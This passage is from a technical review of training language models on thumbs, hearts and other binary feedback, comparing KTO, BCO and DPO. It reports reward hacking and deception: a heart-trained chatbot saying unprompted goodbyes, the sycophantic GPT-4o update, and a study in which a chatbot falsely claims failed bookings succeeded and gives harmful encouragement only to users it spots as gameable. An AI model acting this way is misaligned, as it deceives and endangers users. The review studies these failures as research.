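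People also disagree about which response is better, and this noise harms testing more than training. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each pair of responses from Meta's social chatbots. They trained one reward model on a randomly chosen verdict per pair and another only on pairs where all three agreed. On unanimous test pairs, the two models reached 71.0% and 70.9% accuracy, against 66.8% for a baseline without this training. On test pairs labelled with one random verdict, the first model scored 60.2%, while the second and the baseline both scored 59.0%. A developer who tested on single verdicts would hardly have noticed the improvement. Users' clicks are probably noisier still, since these annotators were trained.

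Users' praise can also reward the wrong behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) covers follow-up messages in two public chat logs, LMSYS and WildChat, in which users praise or criticise the previous answer. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. The researchers read these prompts and found that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers came from attempts to get around the model's safety training. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, so the problem depends on who is using the system and why.

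A user can also be sincerely pleased with an answer that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In data from users who submitted feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion had above-average thumbs-up rates. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, but a thumbs-up records how the draft looked before they sent it. Because these users chose to give feedback, the comparison doesn't show how users in general would have rated these conversations.

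### Training on Love Reactions

Han and colleagues first trained a reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict whether a response would get a Love Reaction (a heart). They labelled every response without a heart as negative, so a satisfied user who didn't react counted the same as an angry one. Hearts are so rare that 97% of random batches of 32 would contain none, so they raised the share of responses with hearts to 10% of the training data.

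They chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day responses that a user gave a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who like the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

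The reward model predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts in live tests. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, repeatedly sampling four responses and training on the selected one. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

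| Weight on the heart reward | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller increase is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The larger increase is well supported, but hearts are so rare that it amounts to only about 280 more per million responses. Han and colleagues say their training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop.

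The "bye" column shows the model exploiting a user habit. People often give a heart when a conversation ends, and responses containing "bye" are twice as likely to get one. The most heavily trained version started saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving, in one case repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Even if the extra farewells attracted hearts at double the usual rate, they would explain only about 2 points of the 28-percentage-point increase. Most of the increase probably came from the model's more cheerful tone, and it was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

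The reward model also scored some appropriate refusals too low and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Filtering out unsafe examples barely helped with the refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate.

### A smaller role for user signals

Meta gives users' reactions less influence in training its social chatbots, which let users talk to invented characters. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions built between January 2024 and September 2025. Their main reward comes from annotators' comparisons, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They also trained classifiers to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Of these, they used only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions, and only to select responses for training. They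 say using such signals well in reinforcement learning is still an open problem.

The choice of signal strongly affects a model's behaviour, including in ways that don't make its answers better. A model trained on hearts learned to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Training on whether users continue would instead encourage more follow-up questions.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in seven-day live tests. The overall results don't show how much the user signals contributed, because they combine the signals' effect with those of new training data, annotators' preferences and image generation. Isolating that effect would require comparisons with and without the signals. Engagement may also rise without any improvement in the answers.

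### KTO on public chat logs

Liu and colleagues tested KTO itself on real users' reactions, treating praised answers as good and criticised ones as bad. They used GPT-4o-mini to find the praise and criticism. In conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages it flagged were really feedback, and it found only 36% of the real feedback. The table gives scores on MT-Bench and on WildBench, a harder benchmark of real users' requests.

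| Training | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on LMSYS | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| KTO on WildChat | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |

KTO barely changed Vicuna's score on MT-Bench and lowered its score on WildBench. Mistral improved, especially when trained on WildChat, but it started from such a low level that it may mainly have learned how a chatbot answers. WildChat's answers came from OpenAI's GPT models, while most of the LMSYS conversations used Vicuna-13B, so the better results with WildChat may come from imitating better answers. SFT on new answers from GPT-4o-mini usually did much better than KTO, but it trained the models to imitate a stronger one, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of the feedback.

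Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts where users had criticised the original answer, either with the user's complaint or from scratch. A reward model rated the answer informed by the complaint higher only 48% of the time, even when it was given the complaint. They concluded that such feedback is a noisy training signal.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges are at fault. They inserted an error into correct answers to difficult prompts and asked two models to improve them, with or without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix the error. The explanation raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. When only the version written with feedback fixed the error, a stronger model acting as judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that version 81% of the time for Qwen but only 55% for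 Gemini 3 Flash. The judge seems to miss errors that a model of similar ability also misses.

The judge did even worse with complaints from real conversations, at 54% and 34%. These figures are less reliable because the automatic check of whether a complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with a human annotator.

A bare thumbs-down contains much less information than an explanation. When the models were told only that something was wrong, the share of errors fixed rose by 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. The models received this feedback while revising an answer, so the experiments don't show what training on it would achieve. But they suggest that a test scored entirely by a language model could undervalue real feedback.

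### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), gives more causes. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. Together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The thumbs reward probably amplified the shift because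 users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and in some cases memory also made the effects worse.

OpenAI therefore treats the thumbs data as a likely contributor, but doesn't claim it was the only cause. It hasn't said how much weight the new reward had, or published a comparison with a model trained without it. The episode is good evidence that thumbs data can do harm as part of a larger system, but we can't tell from it how much.

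According to OpenAI's account, its release checks included no test for sycophancy, and its other offline tests looked good. Small live tests also looked good, but they partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used, so they could miss the same problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

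### Models that learn whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could happen if a developer kept training on approval. It used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds, each starting from the model the previous round produced. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, another language model generated their feedback, and KTO trained the chatbot on the especially good and bad conversations.

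The simulated users asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice on risky actions or views on politics. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to react badly when told about an error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In the emotional-support conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted to hear that.

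The researchers then made only some of the emotional-support users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving the others sensible advice. It recognised gameable users from descriptions of their character, even when those descriptions didn't call them gullible. Feedback from the other 98% offers little protection because their conversations look different, so the model can satisfy both groups by learning to tell them apart.

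Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- They mixed in safety data, with preference pairs split into good and bad examples. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the emotional-support conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about the result and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

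Larger models behaved similarly, as did models trained by repeatedly imitating well-rated responses, so the problem isn't specific to KTO. Pairwise data from the same users would probably have the same flaw, since a user who rewards harmful encouragement would also choose it over sensible advice.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were language models following prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the scenarios were unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users if they exist, but not how common they are.

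### What simulated thumbs can predict

A test on thresholded ratings can show whether a method learns from one response at a time, remains stable and handles imbalanced labels. A method that fails with a consistent judge and a label on every response is unlikely to succeed with real clicks. Flipping some labels at random can also predict how methods handle accidental clicks.

A test on simulated thumbs can't predict how much a product will improve, because the judge's threshold defines what counts as good. If real users consistently give hearts to farewells or flattery, those labels are systematic errors, which even KTO's flattened gradient doesn't filter out. A method that fits the labels better may then learn these errors more thoroughly. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the model that gained the most hearts also lost the most helpfulness. The ranking of two methods on simulated thumbs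 could therefore reverse on real ones, especially if one wins by moving further from the reference model.

Better simulations could narrow the gap. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* turns UltraFeedback's ratings into binary labels and then hides most of them, with response rates that depend on the topic and on whether the user was satisfied. The paper uses this data to estimate a model's quality, but a developer could train on the same kind of data. The simulation still keeps about 17% of the labels, far more than most products collect. It also assumes that users never approve a bad answer or reject a good one, so it tests how a method handles missing labels but not wrong ones.

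In studies of deployed systems, Han and colleagues and OpenAI used thumbs or hearts as rewards in larger systems, and Liu and colleagues tested KTO but not BCO or DRO. None of them compared these losses on the same log of real clicks, so a ranking based on simulated thumbs is still a guess about which loss would serve real users best.

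## What the comparisons between paired and unpaired training show

To compare paired and unpaired training, researchers reformatted annotators' and language models' judgements to suit each method. Most experiments train KTO or BCO on pairs that have been split up and compare the results with DPO, so they don't test training on prompts that only ever had one response. Two experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues come closer, because they keep only one response to each prompt.

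### Pythia and Llama from 1 to 30 billion parameters

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion) on a mixture of Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. They used the preference pairs for DPO and split the same pairs into individual responses for KTO. GPT-4 compared each model's response with the SFT target for the same prompt, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

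Before introducing KTO, "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tests a cruder way to learn from binary labels. It uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. PPO normally trains on fresh responses from the model, but here it trained only on logged ones. Training raised the probability of each token in a preferred response until it was four times the reference model's, and lowered the probability of each token in a rejected response until it was a quarter of the reference model's. Although this loss scores each response separately, it matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama. It was, however, unstable and sensitive to its settings.

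When both methods followed SFT on some of the preferred responses, KTO performed about as well as DPO at every size from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, with statistically significant differences at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on Pythia.

The results after SFT are more useful to a developer, since the recommended recipe for DPO starts with SFT. Without it, the DPO-trained Llama models rambled and invented conversations, which a judge looking for conciseness would penalise heavily, while KTO left the length of responses roughly unchanged. SFT didn't always fix the problem. When a user asked the 30-billion-parameter model for shows like *Breaking Bad*, the version trained with SFT and DPO gave a vague suggestion and then wrote several more turns for both the user and itself. The KTO version named three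 shows and added no further turns.

KTO can work without SFT, which is a practical advantage, but how well it works depends on the model. The 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT and KTO. In later runs with newer models, each using its recommended settings, skipping SFT made little difference to Llama-3-8B. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 3.6 points on AlpacaEval without SFT but fell from 32.4 to 20.4 on the reasoning tasks in BBH.

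### UltraFeedback with one response per prompt

For a closer comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, the Mistral-7B model from their ablations, for one epoch on UltraFeedback. They ran KTO both on all the pairs, split into single responses, and on only one response per prompt, which halved the data. The table also includes ORPO, a pairwise method, and the concave version of KTO, which replaces $\sigma$ with the $\log\sigma$ that DPO uses.

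| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| ORPO | 57.1 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 47.5 | 38.5 | 5.0 |
| KTO, broken-up pairs | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| Concave KTO, broken-up pairs | 58.3 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

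KTO's lead of 13.5 points over DPO on GSM8K is probably real. If each model answered 200 problems, as seems likely from the scores, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points. The methods score almost the same on MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming), and standard KTO does worse than DPO on TydiQA.

KTO did only slightly worse when trained on one response per prompt. It still beat DPO by 10 points on GSM8K, with half as many responses to learn from. This run also addresses the possible objection that KTO led in the main comparison because it made more updates. Every method used a batch size of 32, so if DPO's batches held 32 pairs, KTO made twice as many updates per epoch when the pairs were split into single responses. With one response per prompt, both methods would make the same number of updates, and KTO kept most of its lead.

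However, the DPO model was weak. It gained only 1 point over SFT on GSM8K and 1.4 on AlpacaEval 2, and it lost 2.2 on BBH. Chen and colleagues trained a similar Mistral model with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs and raised its MT-Bench score from 6.45 to 7.34, so DPO can do better on this data. Both methods used DPO's default learning rate, which is below the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. This gave KTO no obvious advantage, but the default may not have suited DPO in a single epoch either.

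The concave version of KTO trains on the same separate labels as standard KTO, but scores within 2.5 points of DPO on all six benchmarks. Discarding the pairing therefore made hardly any difference here when the loss contained a logarithm. This suggests that nearly all of KTO's advantage came from its flattened loss, which gives little weight to responses that are already very likely or very unlikely under the model. A pairwise loss might benefit from the same flattening.

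### OpenAssistant and the human evaluation

The second experiment with one response per prompt used Mistral-7B and OpenAssistant. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the dataset's replies. The table gives win rates with 90% confidence intervals.

| Model | Win rate, % |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before alignment | 52.5 ± 3.7 |
| DPO | 60.0 ± 3.7 |
| KTO, broken-up pairs | 65.2 ± 3.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1 ± 3.6 |
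| Mistral-7B-Instruct, the official chat model | 62.1 ± 3.1 |

Keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the training examples, but probably a smaller share of the information. A 72% cut means that the average prompt had supplied about 3.6 labelled examples, and some of these may have been repeats. For example, if volunteers ranked three replies and every combination became a pair, the middle reply would appear twice, once labelled good and once labelled bad. Sampling one example per prompt removes such contradictions, but it also removes the other replies.

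Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO still outperforms DPO in this setting. But the lead is 3.1 points with a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. The result is still encouraging, because KTO seems to have at least matched DPO with far fewer examples.

Human judges saw a larger difference between DPO and KTO trained on all the responses. An annotation company's workers compared the models' outputs with OpenAssistant replies on 214 prompts, after skipping questions that needed specialist knowledge. KTO won 72.9% of its comparisons and DPO won 62.1%, a statistically significant difference. The workers didn't compare the two models directly or judge the version trained on one response per prompt. They agreed with GPT-4 on about two thirds of individual verdicts.

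Both one-response experiments and the experiment that discarded 90% of the good examples still used labels from comparisons. In all three, random sampling meant the label could not be inferred from the prompt.

### Do KTO's two explanations hold up?

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected binary labels to be a weaker signal, which developers could offset by using more data. But KTO did as well as DPO or better on the same data, and they offer two theoretical reasons why.

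First, a model can fit people's preferences without maximising how much they value its responses. The proof adds the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as in the earlier example of two prompts, but if the reference point stays fixed, it changes how much people value the responses.

The theorem doesn't explain why a KTO-trained model should write better responses. The two reward functions in the proof lead to the same optimal policy and therefore the same text, so users would have no reason to prefer one model's answers to the other's. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the theorem helps explain why KTO's lead was larger with human judges (10.8 points) than with GPT-4 (5.2 points), but both figures are uncertain enough that the difference between them may be due to chance.

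The second explanation is that KTO copes better with errors and contradictions. As described earlier, its gradient fades on examples that conflict strongly with what the model has learned, and it sides with the majority when judges disagree. For DPO, if a share $p$ of judges prefers response $a$ to response $b$, the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}.$$

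A reference model that strongly favours $b$ can therefore outweigh the majority.

This can't explain the UltraFeedback results. A contradiction requires at least two judgements of the same pair, and the UltraFeedback pairs come from a single set of GPT-4 scores. Those scores also can't produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Even with repeated judgements, the reference model would need an extreme bias, about 58 to 1 in the earlier example.

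Tolerance of mislabelled examples is a more plausible explanation, because GPT-4 can score two responses in the wrong order. The poor results of the concave version are consistent with this, but also with some other benefit of the flattened loss, such as giving little weight to correctly labelled examples that a 7-billion-parameter model can't learn. A researcher could separate these possibilities by flipping a growing share of the labels and checking whether KTO's lead over DPO widens. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead varied the model and the dataset, which changes many other things as well.

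### BCO, KTO and DPO on newer models

In 2025, Jung and colleagues compared DPO, KTO, BCO and a plain cross-entropy classifier on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first ran SFT on the preferred responses, then trained with each method using three random seeds. They used GPT-4o to compare the outputs with the preferred responses in the test set.

On UltraFeedback and Capybara, where the binary labels came from splitting up preference pairs, KTO and the plain classifier improved on SFT but generally trailed DPO. BCO mostly matched DPO. It scored higher on UltraFeedback with the two larger models, but the differences were not statistically significant. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a loss can work without pairs, because BCO trained on the same responses as DPO and performed as well or nearly as well.

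Jung and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to compare the methods on ratings instead of reformatted preferences. For DPO, they marked the response with the higher helpfulness score as preferred and dropped ties. For KTO and BCO, they labelled responses that scored 4 as thumbs-up and the rest as thumbs-down. They used the same prompts for every method, which gave 7,221 pairs for DPO and 14,442 labelled responses for KTO and BCO. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two with 3 billion parameters.

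The HelpSteer2 data is closer to broken-up pairs than it looks. Only responses with the top score of 4 are labelled good, and ties were removed, so two responses to the same prompt can't both be good. Good labels make up 38.65% of the records, or about 5,580, and each must belong to a different prompt. So in about 77% of the pairs, the better response is labelled good and the worse one bad, as in a broken-up pair. In the remaining 23%, both responses are labelled bad, so KTO and BCO push both down, whereas DPO widens the gap between the better response and the worse one.

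Those 23% may explain why BCO did better against DPO here than on UltraFeedback, since the labels here contain something the pairs don't. But the researchers also handled the label imbalance differently for each method. For BCO, they repeated good examples until the two groups were balanced, whereas the weight they report for KTO would have made the imbalance worse.

The HelpSteer2 experiment also kept two rated responses for every prompt, so it tests a different label format and can't show how well BCO would work without the second response. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, but annotators supplied the ratings. Jung and colleagues name the lack of benchmarks with real binary feedback as their main limitation.

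They also ran DPO on the two instruction-tuned models from the earlier comparison of KTO and BCO. The table gives each unpaired method's score minus DPO's.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: KTO | Llama-3.1-8B: BCO | Qwen2.5-7B: KTO | Qwen2.5-7B: BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | +0.07 | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.19 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | −2.6 | +2.6 | −2.7 | −0.4 |
| Arena-Hard | −1.7 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +2.8 |

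BCO leads DPO in five of the six columns, and KTO trails DPO in five, but many of the differences are within the noise. The intervals on the Arena-Hard scores extend roughly two points in each direction. DPO also barely changed Qwen's Arena-Hard score, which was 47.7 before training and 47.8 after, so beating that run is weak evidence that a method would beat a well-tuned DPO.

Pairwise methods differed from each other more than BCO differed from DPO. IPO had the best AlpacaEval score on both models, at 30.3 for Llama and 33.0 for Qwen. But on Arena-Hard, Llama trained with IPO scored 20.4, nine points below DPO, and its answers averaged 432 tokens instead of 746. A developer therefore can't predict much about how well a loss will perform from the fact that it uses pairs.

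### Images, diffusion language models and translation

Experiments outside ordinary language models also mostly start from pairs. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many steps. Computing the probability of the finished image would require accounting for every possible sequence of steps, so their method, Diffusion-KTO, applies the KTO loss to single steps.

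Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1-5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of human choices between two images for the same prompt. They labelled an image good if anyone had ever preferred it to another, and bad otherwise. An image that won once and lost nine times therefore got one good label, whereas splitting the pairs would have given it one good label and nine bad ones. The rule produced 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. To handle the imbalance, they drew good and bad images in a fixed proportion during training.

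Automatic scoring models then compared Diffusion-KTO's images with those of Diffusion-DPO, its pairwise equivalent. The table gives the share of prompts on which Diffusion-KTO's image scored higher.

| Scoring model | What it measures | Diffusion-KTO's win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics | visual appeal, ignoring the prompt | 74.2 |
| ImageReward | predicted human preference | 78.4 |
| PickScore | predicted human preference | 61.8 |
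| CLIP | match between image and prompt | 53.2 |
| HPS v2 | predicted human preference | 51.6 |

Diffusion-KTO's advantage depends heavily on the scorer. The win rates are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests 500 test prompts and a standard error of about 2 points. The CLIP and HPS v2 results are thus compatible with no difference. People in a user study also preferred Diffusion-KTO's images, but the study used the officially released Diffusion-DPO model for comparison, so the two training runs may have differed in more than the loss.

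Li and colleagues tested several functions for converting rewards to value. The flattened logistic curve worked best, ahead of a concave curve that they describe as close to Diffusion-DPO's objective without the pairs. This agrees with the result on Zephyr, which is a very different kind of model.

Diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several steps, raise a similar difficulty. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the log-probability of a response with a lower bound, estimated by masking random parts of the response and measuring how well the model restores them. The implicit reward is the difference between the policy's bound and the reference model's. Since each example has only one response, training needs half as many passes through the model as it would with pairs.

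The researchers trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on two datasets: UltraFeedback, with its pairs broken up, and kto-mix-14k, a labelled counterpart of a small preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged responses to held-out prompts against the original model's, and ties counted as half a win.

| Responses compared with the original model's | kto-mix-14k, % | UltraFeedback, % |
|---|---|---|
| KTO-trained model | 65.9 | 62.3 |
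| LLaDA-1.5, trained on pairs | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| Dataset's preferred responses | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| Dataset's rejected responses | 47.3 | 40.0 |

Unpaired training clearly improved the model, and a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave nearly the same win rates. The evidence from the comparison with pairwise training is much weaker. LLaDA-1.5 learned from about 350,000 pairs drawn from other sources, while the KTO model was tested on the same kind of prompts it had trained on. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. On UltraFeedback, the KTO model leads by only 2 points, even though it had the advantage of familiar prompts.

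They used the batch's average implicit reward as the reference point instead of KTO's clamped KL estimate. This average can be negative and resembles BCO's shift. Subtracting it raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points across three settings, compared with subtracting nothing. This somewhat supports Jung and colleagues' complaint about the clamp, although the benefit may partly come from reducing the noise in the estimated bounds.

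DPO scored slightly higher than KTO in a small comparison. Vo, Nguyen and Ha (2026), in *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment*, trained a 60-million-parameter T5 model to translate old manuscripts. A person had checked each preferred translation, and each rejected one was a deliberately worsened version. DPO scored 0.654 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with the correct translation. KTO, trained on the same pairs split into separate examples, scored 0.646. Both were far above SFT's 0.509.

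This fits Ethayarajh and colleagues' advice to use DPO when preference data contains few errors, since the researchers knew which translation they had damaged. But the evidence is weak. Vo and colleagues call the differences trends and don't claim statistical significance. They also report a batch size of 1, but KTO's usual estimate of its reference point needs at least two examples.

### Why the results conflict

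Neither KTO nor DPO consistently beats the other. The table shows the differences between them in several studies, all of which used data derived from pairs or rated lists. The differences are in benchmark score for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and in win rate against a dataset's own responses for the rest.

| Study | Model and data | Measure | KTO minus DPO, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Zephyr-β-SFT, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | +4.7 |
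| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Mistral-7B, OpenAssistant | win rate | +5.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Anthropic-HH | win rate | +4.1 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-2-13B, Anthropic-HH | win rate | +8.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Anthropic-HH | win rate | −11.2 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | win rate | +3.7 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Mistral-7B, dialogues | win rate | −0.2 |
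| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | Arena-Hard | −3.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct, 6,113 UltraFeedback pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | +0.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6,113 UltraFeedback pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | +3.7 |
| Jung and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | −2.6 |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | −2.7 |

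Neither the model family nor the dataset explains which method does better, since results go both ways for Llama models, Mistral models and UltraFeedback. Learning rate doesn't fully explain it either. Ethayarajh and colleagues used 5e-7 for both methods in their main experiments, the same value that Jung and colleagues used on UltraFeedback, but the two papers reached opposite rankings. KTO usually needs a higher learning rate than DPO, so the low rate may well have held KTO back in both papers, and something else must account for their disagreement.

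The choice of judge may explain part of the difference between the papers' results. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, models trained with KTO gave shorter responses than those trained with DPO. On UltraFeedback, the 3-billion-parameter Llama averaged 298 tokens with KTO, 326 with DPO and 333 with BCO, and they note that win rates rose roughly in line with length. Their judge looked for depth and level of detail, although its instructions also told it to ignore length. The judge in the 2024 Pythia and Llama experiments looked for conciseness. Shorter responses could therefore have helped KTO in one paper and hurt it in the other. Length can't be the whole explanation, since KTO also trails DPO on the length-corrected AlpacaEval scores.

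The starting model probably matters too. Jung and colleagues ran three epochs of SFT on the preferred responses before comparing methods on UltraFeedback and Capybara, so KTO had little left to gain from making those responses more likely. Zephyr-β-SFT was trained on a different dataset, so UltraFeedback's preferred responses were new to it, and KTO did much better than DPO. The Llama results also fit this pattern, since KTO did better than DPO without SFT and about as well after SFT on preferred responses. The HelpSteer2 benchmark results don't fit as well, because KTO did worse than DPO even though those runs started from general instruction-tuned models.

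Chance and uneven tuning must also explain some of the disagreement. The large deficit that Yin and colleagues found for KTO on Mistral shrank by 4 points when they changed only $\beta$, and many of the smaller differences in the table are no bigger than their standard errors.

Meng and colleagues tuned the competing methods for their 2024 paper on SimPO, and KTO did worse than both DPO and SimPO. That is a good reason for developers who already have pairs to try SimPO first. But KTO's training data came from pairs split into separate responses, so every prompt still had one good and one bad response. If each prompt had kept only one response, KTO would have been the only one of the three methods able to train on the data, because DPO and SimPO need pairs.

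## Designing a fair test

When researchers move from pairs to single labels, they usually change several things at once. The unpaired method gets fewer responses, labels with a different meaning, or a learning rate that suits DPO. A fairer test would collect one pool of judgements, derive every data format from it, and change one thing at a time. This protocol assumes a model of about 8 billion parameters and a budget of 20,000 ratings.

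### What the budget buys

"The same amount of data" can mean the same number of labels, the same number of prompts or the same cost. With 20,000 ratings, a researcher can cover 10,000 prompts with two responses each or 20,000 prompts with one. Comparing methods on these two datasets shows how best to spend an annotation budget. If both datasets instead cover the same 10,000 prompts, the comparison shows how much the second response helps, but the unpaired method gets half as many labels.

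In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. Each comparison cost 1.3 cents, about as much as two ratings, because they asked for it twice, once with the responses in each order. At these prices, about $122 would buy either 20,000 ratings or about 9,450 comparisons.

Ties then remove many of the pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both responses the same rating in 57.4% of cases and called them equal in 47.1% of direct comparisons. At those rates, DPO could use about 4,260 of 10,000 rated pairs, or about 5,000 of 9,450 direct comparisons. KTO and BCO could use all 20,000 ratings from the rated pairs. Other judges produce fewer ties (ties removed under 30% of HelpSteer2's prompts), so researchers should report how many labels they collected and how many pairs they could use.

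Comparing methods on the same number of labels is the best default, because labels are usually the scarce resource and their number doesn't depend on anyone's prices. If a product has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, though, single labels are nearly free and only comparisons cost money, so it would be more useful to report how many single labels it takes to match the results from 1,000 pairs.

### One pool of ratings, six training sets

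The starting model writes one response to each of 32,000 prompts and a second response to 10,000 of them. A judge rates each response from 0 to 4 without seeing any other. UltraFeedback's existing ratings are unsuitable because GPT-4 scored each response while seeing three others. The pool needs 42,000 ratings, but no training set contains more than 20,000.

| Training set | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Label | Change from the row above |
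|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs | 10,000 | 2 | which response has the higher rating | – |
| Broken-up pairs | 10,000 | 2 | good if higher, bad if lower | no record of which responses belong together |
| Thresholded ratings | 10,000 | 2 | good if rated 3 or 4 | label doesn't depend on the other response |
| Half-budget singles | 10,000 | 1 | good if rated 3 or 4 | no second response |
| Full-budget singles | 20,000 | 1 | good if rated 3 or 4 | 10,000 more prompts |
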